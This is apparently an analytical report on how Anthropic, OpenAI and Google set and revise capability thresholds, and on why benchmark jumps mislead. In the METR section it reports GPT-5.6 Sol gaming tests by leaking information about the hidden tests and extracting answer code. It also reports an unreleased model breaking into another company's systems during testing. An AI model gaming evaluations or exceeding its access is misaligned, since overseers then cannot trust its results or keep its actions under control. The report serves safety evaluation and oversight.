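Automating research is unlikely to double the growth of compute as well, at least at first, because chips and power stations take time to build. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its normal rate for the total to double. If a share a of normal progress comes from algorithms, the required speed-up is

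k = 1 + 1/a

The value of k is 3 when algorithms account for half of progress, as in Anthropic's example, and 5 when they account for a quarter. The threshold is therefore harder to reach when a larger share of progress depends on hardware.

OpenAI's condition is much more demanding. One-fifth of the time means five times the rate. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, as above, it would grow about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a full year at that rate. In three months it would grow about 16-fold, compared with 1.7-fold normally. This comparison is rough because OpenAI measures progress in model generations and does not say how much effective compute one represents. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI research, called High, which a model could reach long before this one.

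Google sets no numerical threshold for AI research. Its first level requires only that AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. To judge this, Google may use test results and evidence of how much its own research has sped up. Elicitation is less of a problem here than in biology, since Google does not expect outsiders to try much harder than its own staff to use its models for AI research.

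### Why Anthropic rewrote its rate threshold twice

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included the phrase "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers had pointed out that this compression could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant capabilities.

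On the numbers above, the two readings give quite different thresholds. If researchers became twice as productive and algorithms therefore improved twice as fast, the gain from algorithms would be 9-fold. With a threefold increase in compute, the total would be 27-fold, well short of 81-fold. Even 27-fold is a generous estimate, because doubling research work does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but anyone who had understood the threshold to mean productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach it sooner.

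The July revision, version 3.4, addressed a more difficult case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress relative to what it would have been without AI, but progress is no faster than before. Suppose good ideas are becoming harder to find, so that progress would have slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold without AI tools but stays at 9-fold with them. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years of 3-fold progress now happen in one (3² = 9).

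Anthropic decided that AI help that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere would not meet the threshold. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It also has to be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend will lead to still faster progress. Anthropic set these conditions because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, progress might just continue at its existing rate.

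That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it doesn't cover all automated research. In the example, AI supplies half of the progress, and the company may depend on it heavily without meeting the second alternative. A separate threshold partly addresses this. It applies to AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as those a developer uses to train and test their successors, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. That threshold does not depend on how fast capabilities improve.

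Anthropic concedes that the rate threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also told investors in a stock-market filing that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might not recognise future ones in time. The threshold's wording partly allows for this, because Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it expects progress to double, without waiting to observe it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

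Anthropic can continue development after crossing the threshold, but it commits to a list of measures, including ambitious research on security, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also promises to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of programmes that had rewarded outsiders for breaking its biological weapons filters. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covered only these filters, not the company's other safeguards.

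### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Thresholds work as a warning system only if the developer doesn't move them when they become inconvenient. Of the three policies, Anthropic's has the longest record for judging this. It had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) paired each level of capability with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company would use tests specified in advance to tell when a model was approaching that level.

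Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced those tests with an affirmative case, in which Anthropic would have to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Suppose the old rule had set a limit of 50% on a biology test and a model scored 45%. The old rule would have let the company continue, but the new one would require it to explain why 45% meant that the model was far from being able to help a novice make a weapon, and a weak test or poor elicitation would weaken its argument.

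Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants. Second, its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance had become impractical. The first concern is justified, because test designers in 2023 could hardly have anticipated models that use tools for hours at a time, and a model can get a top score on a test without being dangerous.

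The change made the policy more sensitive to good evidence, but it also made decisions harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether 45% is below 50%, but two experts may disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. If they do, the company that wants to release the model makes the decision, so the policy now depends more on the company's judgement.

Anthropic's review of the first year found that it had not always followed its fixed rules as written. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. One set of tests was not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better ways to track whether it followed them.

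The same revision demoted autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adapt without human help. It had been a threshold for stronger safeguards, and became a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more, and that it no longer believed this level of ability justified the stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research.

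OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split its earlier model autonomy category, kept self-improvement among the areas with thresholds, and moved autonomous replication to its research list because the threat models were not mature enough. The two companies' agreement is only weak evidence that the original threshold was badly chosen, because both had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions and OpenAI acknowledges drawing on Anthropic's policy in other parts of its framework.

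Some later revisions made the policy stricter and others narrowed it. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that theft by the few employees capable of it added little to the risks at that level.

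### What happens when rivals do less

The largest change came with version 3.0 in 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations for each threshold are usually more demanding than its own plans, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

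Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If it paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

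Neither promise applies when one rival is close behind and careless. This exception follows from Anthropic's argument, because stopping alone would reduce the total risk least in that case. But such a case is likely in a competitive industry, and Anthropic itself has to judge how close and how careful its rivals are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 clarified that it remains free to do so.

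The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, it takes effect even if the developer has failed to notice a jump in capability. How much it helps depends on what the developer can find out in two weeks.

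Under the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

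Google takes rivals into account in its ordinary risk assessments. It reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. It also argues that some safeguards, expensive security measures in particular, have limited value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The argument is sound for a single release, but it brings back a moving baseline. If four developers in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk, while the risk compared with a world without such models keeps growing. Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring its published risk reports to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. When the comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit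 Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

### Lower levels at Google and a rewrite at OpenAI

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In version 3.1 of its framework, it added two tracked capability levels below them, for risks that could be significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but not the full safety case that a critical level requires.

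The lower level gives no extra warning if a single generation of models passes both the lower and critical levels. Google also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. It can raise these thresholds if staff conclude that the model is still far from that level.

OpenAI's framework has changed less often but is now due for a larger revision. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* attributes the rewrite to Astra's cyber ability and to an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI was not running new monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated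 what the model could do.

This exposed a gap in a framework that applies most of its safeguards at release. OpenAI does require security during development at the High level and a halt at the Critical level, but both requirements work only if it recognises the level in time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes the stricter rule that developers must have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

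By November, OpenAI had divided the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), staff now monitor all internal deployments in which models use tools. These measures depend less on when a model crosses a threshold, because some apply at every stage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in December the company also proposed shared industry thresholds based partly on perplexity.

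Who carries out OpenAI's framework is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Criticism from outside and the role of law

Independent commentators have mostly objected to what the frameworks leave out. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the framework's treatment of security disappointing. He wanted outside audits or published results of attempted break-ins, a record of past incidents, and a statement of which attackers OpenAI plans to withstand and which it does not. He took the last idea from Anthropic's policy, which let outsiders see exactly what had changed when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in 2025.

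In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework. The first version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests or beliefs. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz accepted that many of its dangers call for a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation and loss of control in a separate document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

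Another concern is the time available for testing. OpenAI's 2025 revision relies more on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. The company says it made this change because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Automated tests are a sensible response to frequent releases, but they only indirectly measure how much a model helps a real novice.

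The other developers among the twelve that published or updated frameworks in 2025 use many of the same ideas, partly because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards are patterned on Anthropic's. GovAI notes that these frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Where legal requirements differ from Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company addresses them in separate documents, so changing the policy does not by itself change what the law requires.

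## Why a jump in a benchmark score is an unreliable trigger

Staff who rely on a sudden rise in a benchmark score to judge whether a model has reached a threshold can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, in which the score jumps although the danger has not, and the company may delay a release or build expensive safeguards unnecessarily. The other is a missed alarm, in which the danger grows without showing up in the score, so the company may release a model without the safeguards it needs. The same test can produce both errors, depending on how testers run and score it.

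### False alarms from scoring rules and harnesses

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber ability with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to find weak machines, steal login details, move from one machine to the next and copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

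| Model | Reported | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | No figure given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | No figure given | 3 of 10 |

The share of attacks completed in full rose from none to 3 in 10, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete 3 attacks in 10, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would complete 6 in 10. Raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

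The real steps are probably not equally hard. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make about 220 steps, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. This would be consistent with a few hard steps near the middle of the attack stopping most attempts, and Mythos Preview usually finishing once it gets past them.

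The rise in completions still matters for attacks that a model carries out alone. But it is poor evidence that a new ability appeared between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It also doesn't show that well-defended companies are in danger, because AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and the test doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts.

A change of harness can produce an even larger jump without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline. In results published on the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

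The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work. The two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but that explains little of the gap, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning set to "none".

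OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the benchmark's public games, the model scored 13.3% in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

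TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, while the gain on the standard harness was 55 points.

A developer needs both kinds of score. It has to test a new model and the last one in the same harness to find out whether the new one is better. But it also has to test the new model in the harness where it performs best to find out what a user could do with it, because users will have that harness's features too. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more flattering score, but in this case that score is also the more cautious one to use for assessing safety.

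### One benchmark and a broader index

The like-for-like gain on ARC-AGI-3 was still very steep. ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, and by September scores in the standard harness had risen from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. A broader measure shows steadier progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points every six months. For scale, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and its o3 147.1 the following April. Globaia, which republishes the data, counts more than fifty benchmarks in the index and puts the record at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4.

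A single benchmark score can rise sharply while the index climbs gradually if most of the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and the three ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation well. Converted to odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%), they are 0.004 for GPT-5.5, 0.085 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.68 for Astra, an increase of about 20 times from each model to the next. On this scale there is no jump, and extrapolating from the first two models would have predicted a score of about 64% for the third. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on three points and a scale chosen after the fact, and because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not the share of tasks a model solves.

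However, a steady index can't show that a jump on one benchmark is harmless. If one benchmark out of fifty went from zero to 100% and the others did not move, their plain average would rise by only two points. Epoch's calculation is more sophisticated, but any broad index will dilute a sudden gain in a single dangerous skill. ARC Prize regards Astra as a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The index is better evidence that capabilities did not all jump at once.

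### Cheating and the time horizon

Scores also depend on what testers count as success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes, and then fits the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

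When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
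|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's is therefore either slightly shorter or more than 20 times as long, depending on how cheating is scored. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest software work. That rule is less clearly right for measuring cyber risk, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself a form of hacking.

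METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A trigger set at, for example, 40 hours would have been met under some rules but not others.

### Faulty tasks

Some scores rise because models were trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Many of the hidden tests required a particular way of writing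 the solution, or features missing from the problem description.

A model should rarely pass such tests unless it already knows what they require. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which described the option the hidden tests checked for. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could easily produce a gain of that size.

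OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the record score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass.

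Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a review completed in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed much the same.

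In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all these errors had caused the software to reject a right answer, a perfect model would have scored 62% before the repair and 100% after. Part of the difference between an old model's score on the first version and a new model's score on the second will therefore come from the repair. Epoch has retested some earlier models on the new version, which makes a fair comparison possible.

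### Too few tasks

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and on a test of that size a large rise may be luck. Suppose one model solves 10% of 43 tasks and its successor solves 20%. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance from one sample of tasks to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks the model solves and n is the number of tasks. It comes to 4.6 points for the first model and 6.1 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 7.6 points, so a gain of 10 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five. The test would need about 100 tasks for the same gain to reach two standard errors.

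A tester can learn more from results on individual tasks than from the totals. Suppose the first model solves four tasks and the second solves nine. If the second solves the same four and five others, it does better on all five tasks where the results differ. An equally good model would do that by chance about 3% of the time. If it fails the first model's four tasks and solves nine different ones, it does better on nine of the 13 tasks where the results differ. An equally good model would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

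AISI's network attack results come from ten attempts per model. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish the attack, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is more informative here because every attempt contributes to it.

Large collections of tasks can have the same problem if only a few are hard enough to matter. METR's collection has 228 tasks, and METR lists 31 of them as taking a person eight hours or longer. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from one group of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop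 mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. METR also warns that error bars have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, so whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous record matters little.

### Good scores and real laboratories

An accurate score can still be a poor measure of danger. By 2025, models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. A trigger based on those tests would have indicated that novices could get expert help from models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with people in a real laboratory.

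Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

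The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

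Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Pass-or-fail results alone would have missed this pattern, much as counting only full completions of the network attack misses partial progress.

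The trial is good evidence that a model with a high biology score doesn't automatically make novices much more capable, but it is weak evidence that current models are safe. Most of the sessions took place before GPT-5 came out, and the models used are now well over a year old. The participants also had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined group with more practice might have got more help even from the same models.

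### Missed alarms

Before April 2026, anyone who tracked only full completions of The Last Ones would have seen zero for every model, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half of the steps on average. A person with some hacking skill might have been able to do the rest.

A small token budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its collection of shorter cyber tests so that results stay comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million in the network attack, and expects the newest models would do better with more. AISI says the lower limit understates what the models can do. Without that limit, they would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons.

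Even with the limit, scores on the tests are close to the maximum. The collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed the limit. A model twice as capable could hardly score higher on these tasks. METR's tests have a similar problem. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The figure of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is extrapolated to tasks at least nine times longer than any METR has.

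Faulty tasks can lower the highest possible score on a benchmark without testers noticing. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If the other problems are sound and no model can pass the flawed ones honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit. Slow progress at that level could easily look like a slowdown in ability when the models were mostly running out of problems they could solve.

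An improvement in a model can even lower its score. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results describe a strictly better model, but its time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, fell from 12 hours to 9. The original model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the curve METR fitted to its success rate across task lengths. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

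Testers may also have the wrong version of the model. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Some people saw results for the early version and so concluded that the model was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. AISI's own figure doubled from 3 to 6 completions in 10 with a newer checkpoint, even though no new model was released. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases another could miss a change of that size.

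Weak elicitation can also keep a score low. So can a model's ability to recognise a test.

### Why a jump is still worth investigating

A jump doesn't have to be a very reliable signal to be worth investigating, because checking a surprising score usually takes much less work than building safeguards, and missing a dangerous model could do serious harm. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test score jumps for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. A jump then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 31% (8 in 26). That is probably too low to justify the most expensive safeguards on its own, but it easily justifies more tests.

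In the same example, two of the 74 models without a jump are dangerous. Seeing no jump therefore lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to about 3%, which may still be too high if the harm would be catastrophic. So it makes sense to add tests after a jump, and to run the tests already planned whether or not one occurs.

Some of the problems above were discovered because a score looked wrong. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness after GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than its results elsewhere suggested, and it first noticed leaked answers when GPT-5.2 passed tests that should have been almost impossible. The checks were also affordable. A full ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. METR says that measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, including human review of suspicious attempts. That is quick compared with training a model,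 but it would take most or all of the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model to improve its successors.

Some jumps hold up when checked against other results. In AISI's tests, a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as its predecessor, though with ten attempts each, the difference could be luck. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the two results are stronger evidence of a real improvement than either alone.

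### Telling a real change from an artefact

The table sets out checks that a developer can make after a surprising score, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Suggests a real change | Suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm which checkpoint, harness, token budget and version of the test produced each score | They match, or the gain remains after retesting the older model | The gain disappears once they match |
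| Look at partial progress as well as full success | Both rise sharply | Partial progress was already rising steadily |
| Compare the two models task by task and calculate the error | The new model solves many more tasks and loses few | A handful of tasks accounts for the gain |
| Read the attempts on newly solved tasks | The solutions are sound | The model cheated or recalled the answer |
| Recalculate under other reasonable scoring rules | The gain remains under each rule | The gain depends on one rule |
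| Have experts check the tasks, including those the model failed | The tasks and answers are sound | Errors explain the gain |
| Run a different test of the same ability, with new private tasks | The new test shows a gain too | Only the original test does |
| Try more tokens, better tools and harder tasks | The new model keeps its lead | The older model catches up |
| Test the link to harm, with defended networks or human participants | People or agents get further in realistic conditions | The higher score makes no clear difference |

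Several of these checks also help find missed alarms. If a score that had been flat rises when testers allow the model more tokens, or if partial progress increases while full completions stay at zero, the original score did not reflect an improvement in the model.

Testing the link to harm gives the most relevant evidence but takes the longest. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time the companies had moved on to newer models. A developer that waited for a similar trial before every release would often get the results too late to use them.

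## How developers decided that thresholds had been reached, 2025–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI first put stronger safeguards on particular models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous, though neither company had shown that they were. Of the decisions in the table, only the designation of Astra on 1 September 2026 rests on a finding that a model had reached the relevant level.

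| Date | Model and level | Developer's conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Filters on requests and answers, tighter security |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | High as a precaution | Stronger safeguards and security, which OpenAI had outlined in June |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | High as a precaution | Cyber safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened with each later launch |
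| 7 August 2026 | Astra, Critical in cyber | Could not rule it out | Stricter security and monitoring, and a pause for work that did not comply |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, Critical in cyber | Reached | More safeguards, and limited access to advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra, biology | High as a precaution, not Critical | High safeguards stayed in place |

### The first precautionary decisions

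Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model could give such help, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model could. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company says that its policy led it to build these filters and that they came at a reasonable cost.

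*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and that the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. A month later, OpenAI made its first decision of this kind, treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High.

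In cybersecurity, the warning was a steep rise in test scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* reports that the best score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began to plan and test as though each new model could reach the High threshold, but did not declare that one had. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High.

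Assuming that the next model will cross a threshold is useful if capabilities can jump between two tests, because the safeguards will be ready whether or not anyone predicted the jump. But this works only if the developer already knows how to build the safeguards for that level and is willing to accept the burden of applying them to a model that may not need them.

### Why ruling out gets harder

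A developer can use an easy test to rule out a dangerous ability if that ability requires the skill being tested. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work can't guide a novice through making a virus. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the full task also requires many skills that the test leaves out, so the developer then needs a harder test.

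The burden of proof therefore shifts as models improve. While a model fails easy tests, its developer can easily argue that it is safe. Once it passes them, arguing that it is either safe or dangerous requires new evidence. Until that evidence exists, a developer that adds safeguards only after proving danger will release the model without them, while one that adds safeguards unless it can rule out danger will include them.

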